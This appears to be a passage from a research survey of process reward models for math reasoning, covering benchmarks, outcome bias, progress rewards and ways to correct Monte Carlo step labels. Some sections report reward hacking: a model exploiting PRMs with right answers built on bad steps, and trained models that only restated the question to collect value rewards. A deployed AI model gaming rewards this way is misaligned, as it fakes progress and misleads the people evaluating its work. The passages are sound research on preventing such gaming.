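PRMBench gives a second comparison between judging steps and choosing answers. Song and colleagues built it by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its main score, PRMScore, combines the F1 scores for recognising correct steps and for recognising wrong ones. People scored 83.8, and the best of 25 models scored 68.8.

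Song and colleagues then used some of the same PRMs for best-of-8 selection among solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ. The table lists the seven PRMs in their main comparison, with the average share of correct answers on MATH and OlympiadBench.

| PRM | PRMScore | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |
| SkyworkPRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |
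| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
| RLHFlowPRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| LlemmaPRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| MathShepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |

Math-Shepherd's PRM ranked second on answers but last on steps, where it scored below the 50.0 of random guessing. Across the 21 pairs of PRMs, the answer and step rankings agree on ten and disagree on ten, with one pair tied on PRMScore. Song and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.05 and warn that a model could exploit such PRMs by producing right answers with bad steps.

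The lack of correlation is weaker evidence of outcome bias than a negative correlation would be, with PRMs that were worse at judging steps being better at choosing answers. The best-of-8 results span only 2.4 points, so small random differences could change their order. The figures mainly show that best-of-8 performance is a poor measure of how well a PRM judges steps.

PRMBench also counts redundant steps and circular arguments as errors, though neither lowers the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what a value model estimates. This explains only part of Math-Shepherd's low score, because the model averaged 45.7 on the categories that test whether steps are sound, compared with 47.1 on these two.

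Math-Shepherd's PRM and ReasonEval-7B detected later errors better than earlier ones, while proprietary language models did about equally well wherever the error occurred. A value model would detect late errors better because a completer has less chance to recover from them. But later steps also come with more context, which could help any PRM.

### Excess credit from unbalanced labels

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that PRMs overcredit plausible but wrong steps because correct steps dominate their training data. Even failed solutions usually have several correct steps before the first mistake. In PRM800K, which has human-written labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct. If this explanation is right, a PRM could pass wrong steps even if it had no bias towards right answers.

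Bayes' rule shows how this could work. If 73.1% of steps are correct, the odds that a step is correct are about 2.7 to 1 before the model reads it. An ideal model then scores the step below 0.5 only if its text is more than 2.7 times as likely among wrong steps as among correct ones, so it passes most doubtful steps. Monte Carlo labels can make the imbalance much worse. In the dataset of image problems described earlier, only 3.57% of steps had no successful rollout, which gives odds of 27 to 1.

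Some benchmark results are consistent with outcome bias. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of wrong ones. The PRM trained on human labels also missed about half or more of the first errors in each part of ProcessBench, while passing at least 86% of the correct solutions. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before judging a step, showed the opposite pattern, recognising 73.9% of wrong steps but only 52.3% of correct ones.

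Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that learns from pairs of steps. Each pair has the same prefix, followed by a correct step in one case and a wrong one in the other. If the PRM scores them *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the model learns to rank the correct step higher without having to push either score towards 0 or 1. To get more pairs, they also use later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. Such a step may be true, but it comes too early to follow from the prefix. The training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

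Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. On ProcessBench, its main effect was to catch more errors while rejecting more correct solutions. On the OlympiadBench subset, the final version located 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but passed only 72.6% of the correct solutions, down from 85.5%, and its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

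A control experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the imbalance explanation. Paired data is balanced, with one wrong step for every correct step. Yet retraining the same PRM on pairs with an ordinary loss, which treats each step separately, lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The pairwise loss lowered it to 61.8% on the same data. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced data alone should have helped more. The retraining may have been too short to undo what the model had already learned, but the experiment is stronger evidence that the pairwise loss helps than that imbalance is the cause.

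Imbalance also can't explain two results for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels missed more errors when the final answer was right, a difference that imbalance would not cause. The PRM trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo solutions rejected more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, but a PRM that gave too much credit would have passed nearly all of them. Imbalance may well make PRMs more lenient whatever the source of their labels. Outcome bias would then add to that leniency on solutions with right answers and counteract it on hard problems.

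The two groups also seem to disagree about how leniency affects best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues say that it inflates the results, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that it limits them. In their simplified model, a verifier either accepts or rejects each solution, and best-of-N picks one of the accepted ones. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are good and *α* the share of bad solutions that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every good solution, then with many samples the chance of picking a good one approaches

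*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.5, this is 46%, regardless of how many solutions are sampled. In the model, wrongly rejecting good solutions has no such effect if the verifier accepts no bad ones, because more samples make up for the rejections.

The disagreement disappears once we define a good solution. Best-of-N counts a solution as good if its final answer is right. Under this definition, accepting a wrong step raises *α* and lowers the limit if the final answer is wrong, but does no harm and may help if the final answer is right. A PRM with outcome bias accepts wrong steps mainly in solutions with right answers, so its leniency does little harm to answer selection. A PRM that overcredits every plausible step also accepts wrong steps in solutions with wrong answers, which lowers the limit.

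## When predicting the final answer is the right goal

The value of a prefix is often the right thing to measure, even though it is a poor measure of whether the prefix's last step is correct. A program searching for an answer has to choose which partial solutions to continue, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, has to choose which steps to make more likely. If the aim is a correct final answer, the chance of reaching one is the natural score for both. On this view, Monte Carlo labels measure something useful, but it is a mistake to call it step correctness.

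### Choosing which branch to continue

Yu and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about guided decoding, where a model samples several possible next steps, a verifier scores the resulting prefixes, and the search continues only from the best ones. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The game separates value from correctness well, because a step can be correct arithmetic and still leave numbers that can't make 24.

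Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, with the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The table shows three possible first steps. **The values are invented for illustration.**

| First step | Numbers left | Correct? | Value (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | Yes | 0 |
| 10 − 4 = 5 | 5, 9, 13 | No, the result is 6 | 0.4 |

No combination of 4, 9 and 23 makes 24, so the second branch can't succeed unless the solver goes back. The third branch contains a mistake, but 10 − 4 is half of the solution, and a solver that notices the mistake can still reach 24.

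If the search can keep only one branch, a perfect step verifier scores the first two equally, so the search keeps the second, a dead end, half the time. Ranking by value keeps the first. If the search can keep two, ranking by value keeps the first and third, which is again the better choice because the third can still succeed.

The same numbers are misleading as judgments of whether each step is correct. The dead end gets a label of 0 no matter how many rollouts we run, even though 10 + 13 is 23. A human labeller might call it a poor idea, as the neutral label in PRM800K allowed, but not false. The slip gets a positive hard label about 98% of the time with eight rollouts.

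Search guided by Yu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter value model solved 78.7% of games with 20 candidates per step. The same generator solved 11% when it always took the most likely next token, and 11.7% by majority vote over 100 attempts. Neither baseline uses a verifier, so the result shows that predicting value helps search, but not that it helps more than judging step correctness.

In a closer comparison, Chen and colleagues ran beam search with either an outcome reward model or a PRM trained on step-correctness labels. They used three base models and four sampling budgets, for 12 comparisons on each test set. The outcome model led in 11 of the 12 on GSM8K. The PRM led in 11 of the 12 on the 500-problem MATH subset and 10 of the 12 on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems. Most of the differences were between one and three points.

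This appears to conflict with the value defence, which predicts that a model trained on outcomes should guide search better everywhere. But the argument is about the true value, and the search has only an estimate. On hard problems, where outcome labels carry little information, a good estimate of step correctness could guide the search better than a poor estimate of the value.

Value is also useful for deciding how much to search. Li and colleagues, whose PRM predicts how reliable its own scores are, stop sampling once the best solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise they take a competitive solution, cut it just before the first low-scoring step, and sample new continuations from there. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and improved accuracy. Wrongly flagging a step does little harm here, because the model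 only rewrites a step that was fine.

### Rewarding progress

Reinforcement learning needs more care, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns a high score. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) agree with the value defence that process rewards should help the model reach the right final answer. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find it. But they reject using value as the reward for a step, because it mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the prefix.

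Their example has two prefixes in a beam. The next step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from one prefix and raises it by 0.20 from the other. Suppose the first chance falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second rises from 0.30 to 0.50 (these levels are invented). Ranking by value favours the step that lowered the chance of success, because it started from a better position. If the search had to stop there and complete one solution, the prefix at 0.55 would still be the right choice. The other step can be the better choice when the search continues, because a beam that always keeps the highest-value prefix may never explore a better approach.

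They therefore reward progress, the change in value that a step brings about. In reinforcement learning this is called the step's advantage. They measure it with a second model, the prover, which plays the part of the completer. If *v*π is the value for the base model, the one they want to improve, and *v*μ is the value for the prover, the effective reward for step *t* is

*v*π(*t*) + *α*[*v*μ(*t*) − *v*μ(*t* − 1)]

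where *α* sets the weight on progress. Search uses this sum directly. In training, the ordinary outcome reward supplies the first term.

Rewarding changes has a useful property, because the changes over a whole solution cancel:

[*v*(1) − *v*(0)] + [*v*(2) − *v*(1)] + … + [*v*(*T*) − *v*(*T* − 1)] = *v*(*T*) − *v*(0)

After the last step, *v*(*T*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while *v*(0) depends only on the problem. The total is therefore highest exactly when the answer is right, whichever prover supplies the values. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a more general version of this result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* and bound the loss when the advantages are only estimates.

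Setlur and colleagues also prove that raw values can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a prover solves a problem 90% of the time. A model that restates the question ten times receives about 0.9 each time, or 9 in total, while a three-step solution with values of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 receives 2.85. When they used raw values from strong provers as rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question. A progress reward gives no credit for restating the question.

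A process reward can also lead a model away from the best outcome if it gives an inferior action the same total as the best one (*Agentic In-Context Learning*, 2026). A reward for step correctness alone can create such ties. In the Game of 24, the steps 10 + 13 = 23, 4 + 9 = 13 and 23 + 13 = 36 are all true, so they receive the same total as three true steps that reach 24.

### Choosing the prover

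The prover can't usefully be the base model, since training on outcomes already uses the base model's own advantages. It also can't be so weak that it always fails or so strong that it succeeds from every prefix, because then no step changes its chance of success and none registers as progress. Setlur and colleagues show that a good prover has to distinguish among the base model's steps without ranking them too differently from the base model's own advantages.

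One way to make a stronger prover is to give the base model *K* attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. The prover then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^*K*, where *v* is the base model's chance of success on a single attempt. This is the same expression as the hard-label target for *K* rollouts. If a step doubles the base model's chance from 0.25 to 0.50, the prover's chance rises from 0.68 to 0.94 with four attempts, but by only about 0.0001 with 32. In their search experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

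Setlur and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH problems. Beam search with the effective reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome verifier. They also report an eightfold gain in compute efficiency over beam search with the base model's value alone, which is a fairer test of the argument. In reinforcement learning, rewarding progress as well as outcomes gave over 6% higher accuracy than rewarding outcomes alone and needed about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better even for training the 9-billion-parameter model.

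These are good results for Monte Carlo estimates, which had previously improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2% in training. But they all measure final answers, and Setlur and colleagues have no automatic way to choose a prover as the base model improves.

### One output for each quantity

Instead of choosing between correctness and value, Chen and colleagues predict both with BiRM, their model with two outputs. The correctness output learns from labels by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and the value output from outcome or Monte Carlo labels. The two share a base model and train together with squared error. To score a prefix, BiRM combines them:

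*f* = *g* + *βh*

Here *g* summarises the correctness scores of the steps so far, *h* is the estimated value, and *β* sets the balance between them. The idea comes from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the length of the path already taken to an estimate of the length remaining.

The analogy with A* is loose because A* minimises a total that includes the cost of the path so far. In a search for a right answer, a past mistake matters only if it makes success less likely, and a perfect *h* would already include that. The correctness term can therefore improve the search only to the extent that *h* is inaccurate.

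In practice it seems to help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from beam search with 100 samples on the 500-problem MATH subset.

| Base model | ORM | PRM | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 41.1 | 42.3 | 46.1 |

BiRM also does better when choosing among complete solutions. Averaged over three test sets and three pool sizes, the Qwen2.5-7B version was right 68.3% of the time. The PRM and a Math-Shepherd model each scored 66.3%, and the ORM 64.7%. On Gaokao2023, increasing the pool from 128 to 512 solutions raised BiRM's accuracy from 47.7% to 50.4%, while the ORM's fell from 43.6% to 41.3%.

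Some of this gain may come from averaging two imperfect scores. Chen and colleagues also applied their formula to existing models from RLHFlow, an open-source project, without retraining them. In one test with 256 solutions, the combination scored 57.8%, against 56.6% for the PRM and 51.4% for the ORM. RLHFlow's PRMs follow Math-Shepherd's method, so both scores estimate value, and neither model was trained on step correctness.

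Error detection on PRMBench provides the clearest evidence that the two outputs measure different things. A model trained for correctness did better on early errors, and a value model did better on late ones, which leave a completer less chance to recover. BiRM beat both at every stage.

### When process scores reward fluent mistakes

The guarantee for progress rewards assumes that the values are accurate and that the reward is for changes in them. Many training methods instead add a PRM's raw scores to the outcome reward. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) argue in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this rewards fluent solutions with wrong answers.

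In their example, the task is to maximise (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*)/(*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81, but the model assumes all four numbers are equal and answers 3/4. Its argument is orderly and uses plausible inequalities, and the PRM-based score for the whole solution is 0.736.

PROGRS samples several solutions to each problem and subtracts the average score of the wrong ones from each wrong solution's score. The wrong solutions to this problem averaged 0.643, so the bonus falls to 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. Right solutions keep their full score. PROGRS then adds a weighted version of the adjusted score to the usual outcome signal. It also lowers the score of solutions whose step scores fluctuate sharply.

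The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on its first attempt after each kind of training.

| Training signal | Samples per problem | MATH subset | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7 | 32.0 | 52.0 |
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4 | 31.3 | 48.8 |
| Outcome and unadjusted process scores | 8 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 54.0 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 59.0 |

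On the first two test sets, using unadjusted process scores gave slightly worse results than using no process scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did better than an outcome-only run on the MATH subset (81.5% versus 77.3%) but worse on AMC 2023 (57.0% versus 66.0%). The sample counts also leave out the compute needed to run the PRM.

The PRM in this experiment predicts the probability of success, but the finding doesn't show that value is a bad training signal, because PROGRS averages the scores over the solution. Even a perfect value model would do badly under that rule. If a solution's values are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and finally 0, every estimate could be accurate, yet the average is 0.6. The solution gets credit for a promising start even though it fails. A progress reward would cancel that credit at the last step, where the value falls from 0.8 to 0.

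Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a constant only from wrong solutions. Besides reducing noise, this makes wrong answers less likely, which amounts to a stronger outcome reward. Some of the improvement may come from that stronger reward. They say that their adjustment leaves the average training update unchanged and only reduces noise, but that would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every solution. In a comparison with four samples per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave 63.8% on the MATH subset, against 74.1% for PROGRS.

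*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) restricts process scores further when training agents that act over several turns. The scores can change how much credit or blame each turn receives, but they can't turn one into the other, so every turn in a failed attempt is penalized to some degree. Setlur and colleagues instead reward good steps in failed attempts to encourage exploration. Which approach is better probably depends on how accurate the process scores are. The stricter rule discards useful information about failed attempts if the scores are accurate, but limits the damage if they aren't.

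### Uses that need step correctness

The cancellation that makes progress rewards safe for final answers also gives every solution that reaches the right answer to a problem the same total reward, 1 − *v*(0), whether its reasoning is sound or two mistakes happened to offset each other. The total reward therefore gives a model no overall reason to prefer the sound solution. Catching right answers reached by bad reasoning requires scoring the steps themselves.

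How much this matters depends on how often solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such solutions are frequent on Olympiad problems, but Lightman and colleagues suggest that even MATH may overstate the weakness of checking only final answers, because other fields may have fewer of them.

A person who oversees a model's work also needs to know whether each step is correct. A low value can mean that the step is false, that it is true but leads nowhere, or that the problem is hard for the completer. The reviewer would respond differently in each case but can't distinguish them from a single number. In the Game of 24 example, a reviewer who followed the values would spend time on the correct step 10 + 13 = 23 before looking at the incorrect step 10 − 4 = 5. Separate outputs like BiRM's could at least show the reviewer whether the step was scored as likely to be wrong or only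 as unlikely to lead to the right answer.

Proofs are the hardest case for Monte Carlo labels. A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion, so every rollout can end with the right sentence even if its argument is bad. Checking only the conclusion would therefore give nearly every step a positive label. A formal proof assistant avoids this by checking each inference by computer, so a rollout succeeds only if the whole proof is valid. For a proof in ordinary language, someone or something has to judge the steps before a rollout can count as a success, which Monte Carlo labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

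## Correcting Monte Carlo labels

To find wrong steps, a PRM needs labels that record whether each step is correct, and more careful sampling alone can't provide them. *From Static to Dynamic* starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, while the success rate remains uncertain. Steps with a success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. The soft labels in both groups have a standard deviation of roughly 0.11, because √(0.5 × 0.5/20) and √(0.1 × 0.9/7) are nearly equal. With GLM-4-9B generating the steps, beam search guided by the resulting PRM averaged 32.2% accuracy over four test sets, compared with 30.1% for a PRM trained on human labels. But however efficiently the rollouts are allocated, a correct step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten still gets a label near 0.1.

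Three other repairs try to bring the labels closer to step correctness.

### Keeping solutions on which two labellers agree

Zhang and colleagues proposed consensus filtering, which discards doubtful solutions without trying to correct their labels:

1. Run eight rollouts after each step and give it a hard label. The first step with no successful rollout is the Monte Carlo location of the error.
2. Have a judging model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the solution paragraph by paragraph until it finds an error.
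3. Keep the solution if both methods name the same step, or if neither finds an error. Otherwise discard it.

Discarding solutions where the rollouts and a judge disagree about which step contains the error can remove both kinds of labelling mistake. An accurate judge will name a different step whether the rollouts place the error too late or too early.

Labels can be quite reliable when two mediocre labellers agree on them. As an invented example, suppose the rollouts locate the first error correctly in 50% of solutions and the judge in 60%, their mistakes are independent, and a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of eight other positions. Both are right in 30% of solutions, and they make the same mistake in 0.5 × 0.4/8, or 2.5%. The filter then keeps the 32.5% of solutions on which they agree, and 92% of those have the right label.

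The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions from the earlier comparison. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, which had an average F1 of 40.1, and about as well as the one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, which scored 46.5. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed without reducing the labelling work, since it required running the judge on every solution in addition to the rollouts.

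The gain was far larger on a second set. Zhang and colleagues filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million and used the same recipe to train the two models they released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3. In the group's earlier trial, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered labels from a set of about three million scored only 40.2.

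Filtering appears to have added about six points in one case and 33 in the other. But the second filtered set is over four times larger and includes solutions by Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas the solutions in the first came from older Qwen2-Math models. The published comparisons don't separate the effects of filtering, dataset size and solution source, so the score of 73.5 can't be credited to the filtering rule alone.

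The smaller released model also outscores its own judge, which scores 61.2 when prompted directly. A PRM that had only learned to copy the judge would be unlikely to do that, so the rollouts probably helped. Rollouts are a useful check on the judge because they fail for different reasons. For example, a judge may overlook an arithmetic slip that leads every rollout to a wrong answer.

On the filtered set, hard labels did much better than soft ones, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lower noise, but the filter also changes what the experiment compares. In solutions that pass the filter, the hard labels match the judge's verdicts, with 1 for every step before the error and 0 at the error. The soft labels for the same steps still record the completer's success rate, so a correct step may get 0.25. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing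 step correctness with value as training targets on identical solutions, and step correctness gives better results.

The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. In best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority vote by 1.4 points when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, but trailed it by 0.3 points when the 72-billion-parameter version wrote them.

### Comparing a step with the completer's usual success

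The judge in consensus filtering is a large model with its own ability to find errors. In *SCAN*, Ding and colleagues tried to correct the labels without one. They start from the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which estimates *v*(0), the value before the first step:

1. Have a model write 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and record the share with the right answer as *v*(0).
2. Discard the problems that the model usually fails.
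3. Accept the right-answer solutions to the remaining problems as fully correct, without any rollouts.
4. For each wrong-answer solution, run eight rollouts after each step in turn, and stop at the first step where none succeeds.
5. Soften the labels of the two steps just before that point, and give earlier steps ordinary hard labels.

If *y* is the share of rollouts that succeed, the softened label is

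min(*y*/*v*(0), 1)

The step where every rollout fails is still labelled 0. Skipping rollouts on solutions that reach the right answer saves a lot of compute, and Ding and colleagues put the total at 6% of the compute used by ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

In the invented counts for the cosine problem, seven of eight rollouts succeeded after step 1, two after the false identity in step 2, and none after step 3. If the completer solves this problem from scratch 80% of the time, the softened label for step 1 is 0.875/0.8, which the formula caps at 1. For step 2 it is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, whereas the hard label was 1. A threshold of 0.5 now correctly places the first error at step 2.

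Dividing by *v*(0) corrects for problem difficulty. If the completer solves the whole problem a quarter of the time, a correct opening with a value of 0.25 gets a label of 1, because the opening has not made success less likely. The division also makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable. The corrected label resembles the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, except that it uses a ratio and always measures from the start of the solution.

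Dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the start of the problem can hide an error. If the completer solves a problem 75% of the time from the start, a few good steps may raise its chance to nearly 100%. A wrong step that cuts the chance back to 75% would then get a perfect label, 0.75/0.75 = 1. Comparing the success rate with that of the previous step would reveal the drop, although the difference between two estimates from eight rollouts each would be noisy.

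Ding and colleagues used a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters to produce 101,000 training solutions for problems from MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 56.8 on ProcessBench after training on these, and 59.1 after 97,000 solutions from two other completers were added. The paper describes this as an improvement from 19.9, which is the same model's score when prompted to find errors, before any PRM training. The 39-point difference therefore includes any gain that ordinary Monte Carlo labels would have produced.

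An experiment that combined *SCAN* with consensus filtering gives a fairer comparison. It used QwQ-32B as the judge and 100,000 solutions in each case. The PRM scored 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with labels from *SCAN*, a gain of about eight points even though the judge was already removing many of the bad labels.

In ablations on the same training set, both softening the labels near the error and dividing by *v*(0) improved ProcessBench and best-of-8 results. PRMs trained on the uncorrected labels soon began to overfit. Softening two steps worked better than using hard labels throughout, which keeps errors that the rollouts placed too late. It also worked better than softening every step, which turns the target back into value. With 30,000 training solutions, estimating *v*(0) from 128 attempts worked better than using 64.

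On ProcessBench solutions, *SCAN*'s procedure cut the share of mislabelled samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Some of this improvement presumably comes from discarding hard problems instead of labelling them better. The improvement was smaller for the Qwen model, which makes sense because its remaining mistakes were mostly late labels on problems it usually solves, and the procedure keeps those problems.

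Ding and colleagues also checked 60 errors by hand. Their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstandings of a concept or formula. The sample is small, but it suggests that the corrected labels teach a PRM more about arithmetic than about unjustified steps. An unjustified step often doesn't harm the final answer, so rollouts provide little evidence against it.

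### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

*SCAN* counts successful rollouts regardless of how they succeeded. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead uses a judging model to discount successful rollouts that had to fix the current step. In the 10101 problem, this correction lowered the PRM's score for the false claim that 481 is prime from 0.889 to 0.426.

Xie and colleagues describe the judge as detecting self-correction, but their prompt gives it the broader task of judging whether the current step is correct, given the problem, the earlier steps and the rollout. The method therefore takes step judgements from another model, as consensus filtering does, although the judge has the advantage of being given a continuation that reaches the right answer.

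They also describe the correction as a high-precision filter, but their own figures suggest otherwise. The table compares corrected and uncorrected labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. Its last two columns are shares of all steps, calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 in the same way as the earlier figures for these completers.

| Completer | Judge | Wrong steps newly rejected | Correct steps newly rejected |
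|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14% | 4% |

Between 23% and 38% of the changed labels had been correct. The highest share, 38%, is in the first row, the pairing that produced the training data. The correction still did more good than harm, since average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3. A larger judge would probably make the correction more precise.

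For true steps from which every rollout fails, which this correction can't help, Xie and colleagues add a second stage, noise-aware iterative training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it score every training step. If its score *p* differs from the current label *y* by more than a threshold *δ*, the score replaces the label:

new label = *p* if |*p* − *y*| > *δ*, and *y* otherwise

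They then retrain on the revised labels and repeat, lowering *δ* from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. The average F1 rose from 44.3 to 57.4.

This works if labelling mistakes are scattered. A PRM trained on many correct subtractions will score another one highly even if its label happens to be 0, and the revision fixes the label. But if correct steps in hard problems are systematically labelled 0, the PRM learns to give such steps low scores. Its scores then agree with the wrong labels, so the revision doesn't change them.

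The results suggest that the method mainly corrects scattered mistakes. On OlympiadBench, the second stage raised the share of first errors found from 22.5% to 35.8%, but the share of correct solutions passed fell slightly, from 61.2% to 60.5%. On Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions passed rose from 55.7% to 61.9%. The score of a smaller PRM with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 26.0 to 32.4 and then 39.0 over the two stages, while the share of correct MATH solutions it passed fell from 76.9% to 68.2%.

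In one of the paper's examples, Xie and colleagues also give the second stage too much credit. The original PRM scored a correct conversion of base-3 212 to decimal 23 at 0.403, and the final PRM scored it at 0.891. They attribute the increase to iterative training, but the PRM from the first stage had already scored the conversion at 0.906.

### Which mistakes remain

The following table gives the percentage of first errors each model found, then the percentage of correct solutions it passed. The table shows how each model's false alarms change with difficulty, but it can't be used to rank the methods because the base models, completers and training sets differ. The training sets range from 128,000 solutions for Xie and colleagues to 1.5 million for Zhang and colleagues.

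| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 / 96.4 | 68.0 / 90.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 |
| *SCAN*, all three completers | 72.9 / 90.7 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 37.8 / 53.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, both stages | 65.5 / 95.1 | 55.2 / 79.8 | 35.8 / 60.5 | 32.9 / 61.9 |

On OlympiadBench, the *SCAN* model rejects about half of the correct solutions, the model from Xie and colleagues about 40%, and the consensus-filtered model about 15%. Of the three methods, only consensus filtering has a judge model read steps after which every rollout failed, so only it can discard false negatives based on another model's assessment.

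*SCAN*'s false alarms are harder to explain, because *SCAN* excludes problems the completer usually fails. Perhaps its PRM was trained on too few sound solutions to difficult problems and so gives unfamiliar reasoning low scores. Its training problems come only from MATH.

Zhang and colleagues report that the two released models locate 53.9% and 58.1% of first errors on average in solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, or about 56% and 66% if every solution counts equally. The same 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 38.2% after training on human labels.

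The next table repeats the earlier test for outcome bias. The first number in each cell is the percentage of first errors located when the final answer is right. The second, again calculated by subtraction, is the percentage located when the final answer is wrong.

| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1 / 68.0 | 48.4 / 58.0 | 56.0 / 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6 / 73.8 | 62.7 / 69.6 | 64.5 / 65.0 |

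On MATH and Omni-MATH, a right answer no longer makes these models noticeably more likely to miss an error. A gap of seven to ten points remains on OlympiadBench, where the PRM trained on human labels also had a five-point gap. The improvement is therefore about as large on solutions with right answers as on those with wrong answers, which is good evidence that the filtered models judge steps and don't just predict answers more accurately.

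This is a little surprising, because the filtered data should contain very few labelled errors in solutions with correct answers. Rollouts seldom lead to an error label in such a solution, so if the judge finds an error, the two disagree and the filter removes the solution. The models must have learned to recognise errors mainly from solutions with wrong answers.

The filter also accepts some flawed solutions with right answers as fully correct when the judge misses the error. On Omni-MATH, 52% of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench contain a wrong step, and the judge passes 91% of the fully correct solutions. If it also passed half of the flawed ones, an assumed rate, they would make up 37% of the right-answer solutions the filter keeps.

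Neither Ding and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report a separate score for these solutions, so their higher overall F1 could come mostly from solutions with wrong answers. This seems likely for *SCAN*, because it accepts right-answer solutions unchecked. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drops step rollouts and trains on final answers alone, so it keeps the same false examples of correct reasoning. Xie and colleagues' judge could catch some of the errors in such examples, but it is less likely to detect an error that the rollout never had to correct.

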